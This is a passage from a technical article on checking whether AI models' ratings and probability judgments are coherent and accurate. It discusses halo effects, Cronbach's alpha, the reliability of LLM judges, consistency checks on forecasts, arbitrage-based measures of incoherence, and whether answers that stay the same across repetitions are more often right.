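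In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their peers on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. The researchers also measured the traits with a word-association test, and the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The word test was so unreliable that even perfect agreement about the traits would have produced correlations of only about 0.5, but the actual correlations were far lower.

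In a case similar to that of the 100 exam questions, researchers interviewed people about their attitudes toward their fathers, bosses and peers. Attitudes toward fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, as we would expect if people have a general attitude toward authority. But attitudes toward peers, who have no authority, correlated just as strongly with both. When the researchers measured attitudes with a checklist of traits instead, the checklist and interview scores for the boss correlated at −0.10. Campbell and Fiske remark that the 0.64, taken alone, might have seemed to confirm the theory.

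How much we can learn from such a table depends on how different the methods are. Campbell and Fiske place agreement between methods on a continuum, from reliability, when the methods are most similar, to validity, when they are most different. Agreement between two prompts to the same model is near the reliability end. Agreement between two models that learned from much the same text is probably closer to validity, but not as close as agreement between a model's ratings and a count of wrong answers would be.

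Discriminant evidence is also never complete. We may show that complexity ratings differ from uncertainty ratings and later discover that the complexity ratings mostly reflect question length.

Psychologists still use the framework, although *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that its later statistical versions have estimation problems and that researchers disagree about which model to fit.

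### Raters with the same correlation

A little algebra shows why one correlation settles so little. Let $c$ and $u$ be a question's true complexity and true uncertainty, and let $g$ be an overall impression that has nothing to do with either. Each rating is a weighted sum of the property, the impression and noise:

$$R_c = a\,c + h\,g + e_c, \qquad R_u = a\,u + h\,g + e_u$$

The weight $a$ measures tracking and $h$ measures halo. We scale the properties, the impression and the ratings so that each has a variance of 1, and assume that the noise terms are unrelated to each other and to everything else. If $\rho$ is the correlation between true complexity and true uncertainty, then

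$$\operatorname{corr}(R_c, R_u) = a^2\rho + h^2$$

The ratings can correlate because the properties do, which contributes $a^2\rho$, or because both contain the same impression, which contributes $h^2$.

Suppose $\rho = 0.5$. A rater that tracks both properties with weight 0.9 and has no halo produces a correlation of $0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.405$. A rater that tracks neither property but has a halo weight of 0.636 produces almost the same correlation, $0.636^2 \approx 0.405$. A rater with a tracking weight of 0.7 and a halo weight of 0.4 also produces $0.49 \times 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.405$.

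A slightly different rater may be more realistic. It responds to complexity with weight 0.636 and reports the result under both names, adding fresh noise each time. Its two ratings also correlate at 0.405.

Outside measures distinguish these raters. In the table below, the number of steps and the error rate each reflect a different property with weight 0.8, and the rest of their variation is noise.

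| Correlation between | Tracks both | Mixed | Rates complexity twice | Tracks neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity and uncertainty ratings | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Complexity rating and number of steps | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Uncertainty rating and error rate | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Complexity rating and error rate | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Uncertainty rating and number of steps | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0 |

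The rater that rates complexity twice is the easiest one to misjudge. Its uncertainty ratings correlate with errors at 0.25, so a researcher who checked only that would conclude that it can partly recognize its own uncertainty. The researcher would also need to check the ratings' correlation with the number of steps, which is twice as strong. Changing one property of a question while holding the other fixed would also show that this rater's uncertainty ratings track complexity.

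### When ratings are too coherent

If the ratings share no impression and their errors are independent, $h$ is 0. Allowing the two tracking weights to differ, the correlation is then $a_c a_u \rho$. Neither weight can exceed 1, because the tracked property can't account for more than all of a rating's variance. Therefore

$$|\operatorname{corr}(R_c, R_u)| \le |\rho|$$

Independent errors in two ratings can only weaken the correlation between them. If the true correlation between two properties is 0.5 but their ratings correlate at 0.8, we can conclude that the ratings share some error.

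We can even put a minimum on it. In the model with equal weights, $a^2 + h^2$ can't exceed 1, and a correlation of $r$ then requires

$$h^2 \ge \frac{r - \rho}{1 - \rho}$$

For $r = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the shared impression must account for at least 60% of the variance of each rating.

That figure assumes an impression unrelated to either property. If the model instead rates complexity both times, the complexity ratings could be perfect and all the error could be in the uncertainty ratings. An excessive correlation shows that at least one set of ratings is flawed, but not which one.

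The ceiling also depends on what "true" means. *Part II* (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021) explains that in classical test theory, a true score is the average a measurement would give over infinitely many independent repetitions, and error is whatever remains. A stable halo would recur in every repetition, so it is part of the true score under this definition. We can't rule out such a halo by asking the model the same thing many times. The ceiling is useful here only if $\rho$ is the correlation between the properties themselves.

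Researchers therefore have to estimate $\rho$, and they can easily get it wrong. In the table above, the number of steps and the error rate would correlate at only $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.32$, because both are noisy. A researcher who took 0.32 for the true correlation would wrongly conclude that the rater that tracks both properties is too coherent, because its ratings correlate at 0.405. We can recover the true value of 0.5 by dividing 0.32 by 0.64, the product of the two weights.

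The true correlation also depends on which questions are chosen. For example, a set might have equal numbers of school and graduate questions, with complexity and uncertainty unrelated within each group but both averaging two within-group standard deviations higher for the graduate questions. The correlation across the whole set would then be 0.5. Someone who estimated it from one group alone would get 0, and would suspect even perfect ratings of the full set because their correlation would be 0.5.

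Chance can also move the observed correlation away from the true one. If the true correlation is 0.5, perfect ratings on 100 questions would usually show a correlation between about 0.34 and 0.63, so chance could explain 0.6, but 0.8 is well outside the range. The rating scale can raise the correlation too. If some solutions have hundreds of steps and the model's ratings rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, the ratings may have a stronger linear relation with uncertainty than the raw counts do.

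A correlation below the ceiling doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. The rater that tracks neither property stays below 0.5, and errors that push the two ratings in opposite directions could hide a large halo effect.

### Cronbach's alpha

When a rater scores many items or properties, researchers often summarize how well the scores fit together with Cronbach's alpha. For $K$ scores with variances $\sigma_j^2$, whose sum has variance $\sigma_X^2$,

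$$\alpha = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

If the scores vary independently, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, and alpha is 0. The more they rise and fall together, the larger the variance of the sum and the closer alpha comes to 1. Cronbach, in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, showed in 1951 that alpha is the average of the coefficients we would get by splitting a test into halves in every possible way. When all scores have equal variance, the formula reduces to

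$$\alpha = \frac{K\bar r}{1 + (K-1)\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between them.

Alpha rises with the number of scores even if $\bar r$ stays the same. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculates that an alpha of 0.80 requires an average correlation of 0.57 with three items but only 0.28 with ten. For our rater that tracks neither property, alpha is 0.58 with two ratings. If it rated ten properties from the same impression, alpha would be 0.87. Cortina notes that researchers seldom question values above 0.70.

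Alpha can be high even when no single factor is common to all the scores. Cortina describes a simulation by Green, Lissitz and Mulaik in which ten items depended on five unrelated factors, two factors per item. A third of the correlations between items were zero, but alpha was still 0.81. Alpha can also be low when each score is repeatable. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. All three measurements would come out nearly the same if repeated, but alpha would be close to 0 because they are only weakly related.

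Sijtsma and Pfadt recommend using alpha only as a lower bound on the reliability of the total score. Critics object that alpha can exceed reliability when errors correlate, and Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that correlated errors contradict the definitions used to derive the bound. The dispute matters little here, because halo raises alpha without making the ratings more valid, whether we count it as correlated error or as part of the true score.

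Similar wording also raises alpha. In *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, Alkhadim (2022) used a program to estimate how much three questionnaire items about doing better than other students overlapped in meaning. Removing the overlap lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.79, although the abstract gives the corrected figure as 0.66. The size of the correction is doubtful because the data came from only 37 students and the method treats similarity of meaning as a correlation between answers. Cronbach and Meehl had warned long before that high internal consistency may lower validity. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, advises treating any alpha above 0.90 with suspicion.

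### Reliability statistics for language-model judges

Researchers now apply these statistics to language models that grade other models' answers. Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that results that seem to be about the judge can instead reflect the material being graded.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu chose at random which claims each answer contained, and often replaced a missing claim with a sentence on a related point. The correct verdict for every claim was therefore known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, judged whether each claim was present, and gave a complete set of verdicts for 180 answers. It got 4.72% of those verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a claim that was missing.

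Zhu then computed KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no scores. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore score about as low as the model did, so 0.52 does not measure the model's reliability.

KR-20 divides the variation in the verdicts into differences between answers, differences between checklist items and a remainder. With one judge and one prompt, the judge never varies, so KR-20 cannot isolate variation due to the judge. The judge's scattered errors go into the remainder and lower KR-20, while errors concentrated in the same answers are counted as real differences between answers and can raise it.

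When Zhu added independent errors to the correct verdicts at the model's own error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The clustering of the model's actual errors brought it back up to 0.522, so the near-perfect match was partly a coincidence. The data also cover only 13 questions, too few to rule out a difference of 0.05.

In simulations, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in the share of claims they contained. The reliability coefficient KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when every answer had the same chance of containing each claim, to 0.68, when those chances differed widely. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate got almost the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, because the less accurate judge scored more varied answers. Zhu criticizes a paper by Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a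 judge, since the figure depends partly on how varied the samples are.

Two other statistics seem to estimate how often a judge makes the right pass-or-fail decision. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark for underlying and observed scores. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often an answer's result matches the one it would deserve on the whole pool. Zhu's figures for a pass mark of five claims are:

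| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

Both statistics are higher for the model than for a judge that never errs. They are useful for studying the checklist and the answers, but they don't measure how accurate the judge is.

Zhu recommends reporting each coefficient next to its value for the correct verdicts, together with the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Without correct verdicts, researchers can at least vary the wording of the instructions and measure how much the scores change. Repeating one prompt is not enough, because a judge can give the same inaccurate scores each time. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the judge's scores were identical in both runs, which would produce a coefficient of 1.000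 however inaccurate they were. Zhu tested one model on a task close to spotting sentences, so the error rates may not apply to harder grading, but the argument about the design doesn't depend on them.

### Items without a single correct rating

The algebra assumed that every question has one true complexity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater may consider several ratings reasonable, because the item lacks context or the instructions are vague. Most rating tasks still make the rater choose one.

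When raters must choose one label, their choices don't show whether they would also have accepted the other. Suppose that 40 of 100 people call a comment toxic and 60 call it not toxic. All 60 could think that only "not toxic" is reasonable, or 30 of them could find both answers reasonable, in which case 70 people would accept the label "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can recover what raters find reasonable from their forced choices only if the task is fully specified, for example by including a "maybe" option with clear instructions about when to use it.

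When raters must choose one rating but consider several reasonable, how they choose affects which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks and found that models differ in how they make this choice. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, while Mistral Small came second to last. When the researchers instead compared decisions about which comments to filter out, based on all the ratings people would consider reasonable, Mistral Small was best and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse. The datasets held only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a range of relations between those choices and the ratings people found reasonable. The 30% figure depends on these assumptions, but the differences in how models choose come from the models' own answers.

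Complexity is similarly ambiguous. A question that takes one step but requires specialist knowledge could reasonably get a 3 or a 7. If a model rates some questions as a specialist would and others as a beginner would, its complexity and uncertainty ratings may rise and fall together for that reason alone. In the algebra this would count as shared error, even though each rating is defensible. The ambiguity can also make a good rating disagree with a good outside measure, for example when the measure counts steps and the rating reflects the knowledge required.

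Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying the task fully where possible and otherwise asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. In their experiments, collecting both a single answer and the full set of reasonable answers for 100 items was enough to correct most of the distortion in the rest. A scale from 0 to 9 would make this harder, since it allows 1,023 sets of reasonable ratings, or 55 if each set has to be an unbroken range. Defining complexity in the prompt as the number of steps in a worked solution would be simpler, and the model's ratings and the outside measure would then refer to the same quantity.

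## Tests of whether a model's probabilities obey logic

Probabilities are easier to test for coherence than ratings of complexity and uncertainty, because logic often determines exactly how they should relate to each other. A researcher can therefore find mistakes in a model's answers about events in 2035 without waiting to see what happens.

### Chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks on three kinds of judgment that are hard to grade one by one. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If White and Black swap sides, the better side should keep the same rating. If no pawns or castling rights remain, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction. The rating should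 also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, and roughly the same after the engine's recommended move.

The engine usually obeyed these rules. In 400,000 positions from master games, the rating shifted by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases when the sides exchanged positions, in 7.1% after a forced move and in 19.7% after the recommended move. Rotating or reflecting the board caused a shift of that size in 19.1% of cases across 200,000 artificial positions. Shifts of more than 0.5 occurred in at most 0.08% of cases for every rule, but one rotation raised White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%. Random sampling misses many such failures. With the engine at a stronger setting, an algorithm that altered positions to make the ratings inconsistent found shifts above 0.5 in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.01% for random positions.

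The researchers tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models in 2023. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Example | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that women will and won't hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | Two phrasings of a question about banana exports get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
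| Change over time | The predicted 100-meter world record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes's rule | $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes's rule, which may partly reflect the scoring. For negation, a strong violation meant that the two probabilities added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. For Bayes's rule, the score was the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 was enough. The researchers also asked identical questions four times and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations under rewording.

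The legal tests used real criminal records and human rights cases. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made each record better or worse, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes. In about 5% of cases, the model denied bail at first but not after the record got worse. A smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

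### What violations and passes prove

When a model's answers break a rule of logic, at least one answer is wrong, but the model may still be a good judge. Leela Chess Zero gave contradictory evaluations thousands of times and would still beat any grandmaster.

The proof also depends on the rule being correct. The negation rule is a theorem of probability, whereas the bail rule assumes that a worse record should never help a suspect. That is a reasonable legal principle, but someone could dispute it without contradicting themselves.

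Passing proves far less, because a forecaster that always answers 50% obeys many rules besides negation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, and a constant answer of 50% satisfies seven. It fails only the rules that require multiplying probabilities or adding parts to get a larger whole. For example, the chance that it rains and the match is canceled should equal the chance of rain times the chance of a cancellation if it rains. The constant forecaster gives 0.5 for the first, but its answers for the second multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

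A forecaster could even pass all ten checks without knowing anything about what will happen. It could invent a complete future and answer 100% for events that happen in it and 0% for events that don't. Its answers would never contradict one another, even if that future were nothing like the real one.

### Measuring incoherence by arbitrage

Counting violations gives a small inconsistency the same weight as a large one. Paleka and colleagues instead measure arbitrage, the riskless profit a trader could make from a set of forecasts.

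Suppose a forecaster assigns probability $F$ to an event, and a trader changes it to $p$. The trader earns $\log p - \log F$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-F)$ if it doesn't. This is the log score of $p$ minus the log score of $F$, where a forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The trader may change the forecasts for several related questions at once, and logic limits which combinations of outcomes are possible. An event and its negation, for example, can't both happen. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee in every possible case:

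$$V = \max_{p}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i \log \frac{p_i(\omega)}{F_i(\omega)}$$

Here $\omega$ is a possible combination of outcomes, and $F_i(\omega)$ and $p_i(\omega)$ are the old and new probabilities of question $i$'s outcome in that combination. If the forecasts are coherent, no guaranteed profit exists and $V$ is 0.

Take a forecaster that gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The trader moves both to 0.5. If the event happens, the trader loses on the first question and gains on the second:

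$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.6} + \log\frac{0.5}{0.4} = -0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041$$

If the event doesn't happen, the two terms change places and the profit is again 0.041 nats. Other prices would be riskier. Moving the forecasts to 0.55 and 0.45 would earn 0.231 if the event happened but lose 0.170 if it didn't. For an event $x$ and its negation, the best guaranteed profit has an exact formula:

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))} + \sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right)$$

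Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1 instead of 1 and give a value of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but their value is 0.057 because log scoring is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1.

Incoherent forecasts always score worse for accuracy than some coherent alternative. For an event and its negation, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 score better than 0.6 and 0.6 whether or not the event happens. But other mistakes can lower the score much more. If the event doesn't happen, coherent forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 score 3.18 nats worse than the incoherent pair.

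### Which checks went with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues then asked whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They tested eight models, with and without written reasoning, on questions whose answers became known after the models' training. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with smaller violations, as measured by arbitrage, had better Brier scores. The third column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass.

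| Check | Rule | Always 50% | Websites | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\neg A) = 1$ | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Same event, same probability | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If $A$ implies $B$, $P(A) \le P(B)$ | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And with or | $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \vee B) + P(A \wedge B)$ | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | $P(A \wedge B)$ lies within the limits set by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
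| Or | $P(A \vee B)$ lies within the limits set by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Parts of "or" | $P(A \vee B) = P(A) + P(\neg A \wedge B)$ | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \wedge B)$ | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \wedge B) = P(A \wedge B \wedge C)$ | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | $P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \neg B)\,P(\neg B)$ | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
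| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the two conditional checks correlated with accuracy on both sets of questions. Results on the negation check did so on one set, but the correlation was in the wrong direction on the other. On the news questions, the three rules that a forecaster would break by always answering 50% had the three highest correlations with accuracy. This fits the idea that a check is more useful when an uninformative forecaster can't pass it. However, ten rules are too few to establish this, and the "and" check correlated fairly well with accuracy despite being easy to pass.

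More capable models may also be better at both tasks. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks together correlated with Brier scores only slightly more strongly. Even good forecasters were far from coherent. The model o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

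Paleka and colleagues tested whether repairing incoherent forecasts makes them more accurate. They replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the trader's prices. The repaired forecasts obeyed the chosen rule better, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. Coherence seems to have been a sign of good forecasting in these models, but not its cause. A model trained only for consistency could therefore learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

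### Incoherent judgments that still track probability

People break the rules of probability too. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared earlier results from people with the answers of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA 2 models. They asked the models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of them were

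$$Z_1 = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \wedge B) - P(A \vee B)$$

$$Z_3 = P(A) + P(B \wedge \neg A) - P(A \vee B)$$

People's answers usually average near zero for $Z_1$, which has two positive and two negative terms. The average for $Z_3$, which has one more positive term than negative terms, is above zero. Sums with two extra positive terms deviate about twice as much. All four models showed this pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

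Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory on which a person imagines a few cases, counts how often the event occurs and combines the count with a prior expectation. If that expectation is centered on 50%, it pulls every judgment toward the middle. An underlying probability $\theta$ becomes, on average,

$$(1 - 2b)\,\theta + b$$

where $b$ measures the strength of the pull. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and the underlying probabilities in $Z_3$ are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The judgments come out at 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so $Z_3$ is 0.10. Each judgment carries the same extra 0.1, which cancels in $Z_1$ but leaves one over in $Z_3$. A rival theory attributes the pull to random errors in counting, and the models' answers don't distinguish the two.

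On either theory, incoherent judgments can still respond to the right property. In the example, the three judgments rank the events in the same order as the underlying probabilities, and they would rise and fall with them. So a model can fail a consistency check because of a regular, correctable distortion, and the failure alone wouldn't show that its judgments rest on surface associations.

When $b$ is 0.5, every judgment is 50%, so the judgments no longer track anything. $Z_1$ is still zero but $Z_3$ reaches 0.5, so again, whether we would notice depends on which one we check.

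### Coherence and error within one model

The correlations with Brier scores compare different forecasters. To decide which of a single model's answers to trust, we need to know whether its incoherent answers are the inaccurate ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this with seven frontier models on problems with known correct probabilities.

In one problem, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. In separate runs, it estimates the chance of closure, the chance that one of the papers, the Vigoum Gazette, is a careful source, and the chance of closure if the paper is careful or careless. The correct values fit together by the law of total probability:

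$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Here 0.258 is the chance that the paper is careful, 0.114 is the chance of closure if it is, 0.374 is the chance if it isn't, and 0.307 is the overall chance of closure. Potash computes the same sum from the model's estimates and compares it with the model's direct answer. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, which are $\log(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

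A residual may only reflect how the model responded to one particular wording. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three wordings. If $\bar r_i$ is the average residual for problem $i$ over the three, and $\sigma^2$ is the typical variance between wordings, the size of the lasting incoherence is

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(\bar r_i^{\,2}) - \sigma^2/3}$$

The subtraction removes the noise that remains in an average of three. A model whose residuals merely scatter around zero will score about 0.

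| Model | Mean residual | Lasting incoherence (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Rank correlation of residual with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
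| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 0.40 |

In the two most coherent models, probabilities differed from the sums implied by the model's other answers by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but more of Gemini's seems to persist when the wording changes. The intervals for the two models overlap, so this difference in persistence is uncertain. Averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's inconsistency more than Gemini's. Longer reasoning on the same question did not detectably change coherence.

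For every model, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the truth. The average error of direct answers with residuals above 0.5 was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of answers with residuals of at most 0.1, though GPT-6.1 Sol had only two residuals above 0.5 and Opus had only four.

Arithmetic guarantees some of this relation. If a direct answer and a sum are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth, so a large residual reliably shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. When residuals were large, Gemini's direct answers were usually worse than its sums, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's sums were usually worse than their direct answers. Even answers with small residuals missed the true log-odds by 0.21 to 0.41 on average. Many of the problems used words such as "usually" in place of numbers, and a model that treats "usually" as 70% when the problem's author meant 85%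 can give answers that are coherent but wrong.

### Coherence without accuracy

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models that make decisions about texts, such as which team should handle a customer's request. The test has 50 rules, and a model passes a case if its probabilities come within 0.05 of what the rule requires. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. The comparison also included a program much like the imaginary forecaster that always answers 50%. It ignored the text and gave every available answer the same probability. It scored 89.4, higher than all the models, although its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing.

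The program satisfied 41 of the 50 rules. It gives the same answer when someone rewords a question or reorders the options, and it gives both a question and its negation 50%. It fails when the number of options changes and their meaning determines how the probabilities should change. For example, it gives each of four options a quarter, so if we merge two of them, the merged option should get a half. Instead, the program gives each of the three resulting options a third. Feng points out that a real model could move toward the program's score by flattening its probabilities without changing which answer is most likely, so its accuracy would stay the same.

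Among the 14 models built on text-generating language models, accuracy ranged from 82.4% to 89.2% and coherence from 64.2 to 83.9. The three most accurate ranked seventh, tenth and fifteenth in coherence among all 21 models. Accuracy varied too little within this group for us to expect a strong relation between the two measures. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation was 0.64, mostly because some types of model did worse on both.

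The failures on negation are more revealing than the overall scores. When Feng negated a question with a standard frame, such as asking whether "yes" would be a false answer, the two probabilities added up to about 1 in only 7% of cases. In 87% of the failures, the model favored "yes" both times or "no" both times. We'd expect this if it responded to the question's topic and largely ignored the negation, which would be a clear case of surface association. The models passed 42% of the time when the opposites were worded naturally, so the clumsy frame may explain some of the failures.

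Very high confidence can also hide incoherence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" Telling the model that the director was Steven Spielberg makes the question easier, so the model's confidence should be at least as high as it was without that information. The test is part of a set called CoherenceBench.

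They measured a Qwen model's confidence in several ways. When they used the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, confidence was lower on the easier question 31% of the time. For the confidence the model stated, this happened only 4.9% of the time. But the model nearly always stated a confidence near 100%, which left little room to violate the rule. Although stated confidence broke the rule less often, it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.83 for agreement among samples.

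The 31% may not all come from incoherent beliefs. Sixteen samples give a rough estimate, so chance could reverse the order of two similar values. Matta and colleagues reply that drawing more samples exposed more inconsistency, but they found this with reworded questions, not with this rule. The share of matching samples may also be a poor measure of what the model "believes".

A model can also become coherent by reading its own earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about future events in 30 scenarios covering negation, rewording and ordered thresholds. When each question had its own chat, the answers violated the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance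 that it wouldn't. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass on a certain date and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

When Filbry and colleagues asked the same questions within one chat, Gemini's violations fell to 10% of scenarios, and another model, Gemma 4, had only one in 30. The forecasts may not have improved, because a model that has already written 35% can answer 65% to the opposite question by subtraction, whether or not 35% was a sensible forecast. Coherence within one chat therefore shows that the model can apply the rule, but coherence across separate chats would be better evidence that its answers have a stable basis.

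The high violation rates across chats also call for some caution. Filbry and colleagues counted a deviation of any size, so answers of 50% and 55% to opposite questions were a violation. Two questions treated as rewordings of each other asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" the same restrictions on mail-in ballots, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The newer models in Potash's study almost always passed simple checks in separate runs, with the probabilities they gave to all the possible states typically adding up to within 0.02 of 1. But those problems supplied all the relevant evidence, which makes a stable answer easier to find than for an open question about politics.

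### Disagreement between judges

The same logic applies when the answers come from different judges. Suppose two models each mark 100 exam answers as right or wrong, and nobody has an answer key. If they disagree on 30, exactly one of them is wrong about each of those 30, so at least one of them has made 15 or more errors. If we require both to be at least 90% accurate, we can tell from the disagreements alone that at least one falls short, but not which one.

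We can sometimes tell that two judges disagree without seeing their individual verdicts, just from how many answers each marks as right. If they grade the same answers and one marks 90 as right while the other marks 60, they must disagree on at least 30, and one of them is wrong each time. A third judge can add disagreements and so raise the minimum number of errors, but a two-to-one vote doesn't prove that the majority is correct.

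Agreement sets no such limit on errors, because judges who agree on all 100 answers could be right every time or wrong every time. To infer accuracy from their agreement, we need a further assumption about how their errors are related, as with Lewis's witnesses.

The proof from disagreement itself assumes that each exam answer has a single correct mark. If a vague answer could reasonably pass or fail, two good judges may disagree about it without either being wrong.

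## Whether answers that stay the same are more often right

Few judgments are linked by rules as strict as those of probability, but we can ask a model any question again, or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. As with the logical checks, comparing how stable the answers are can help us decide which of a model's answers to trust, or which of several models to trust.

Consistency can help us tell which of two models is more accurate without helping us tell which of a model's answers are right. Suppose a strong model repeats its answers 95% of the time and is right 90% of the time, while a weak one repeats its answers 50% of the time and is right 40% of the time. The more consistent model is also the more accurate one. But if each model has the same error rate on its stable and unstable answers, consistency won't help us find its errors.

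### Fifty answers to every question

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, made the comparison between items on a large scale. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course put each of their assigned questions to models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, and checked whether that answer was right.

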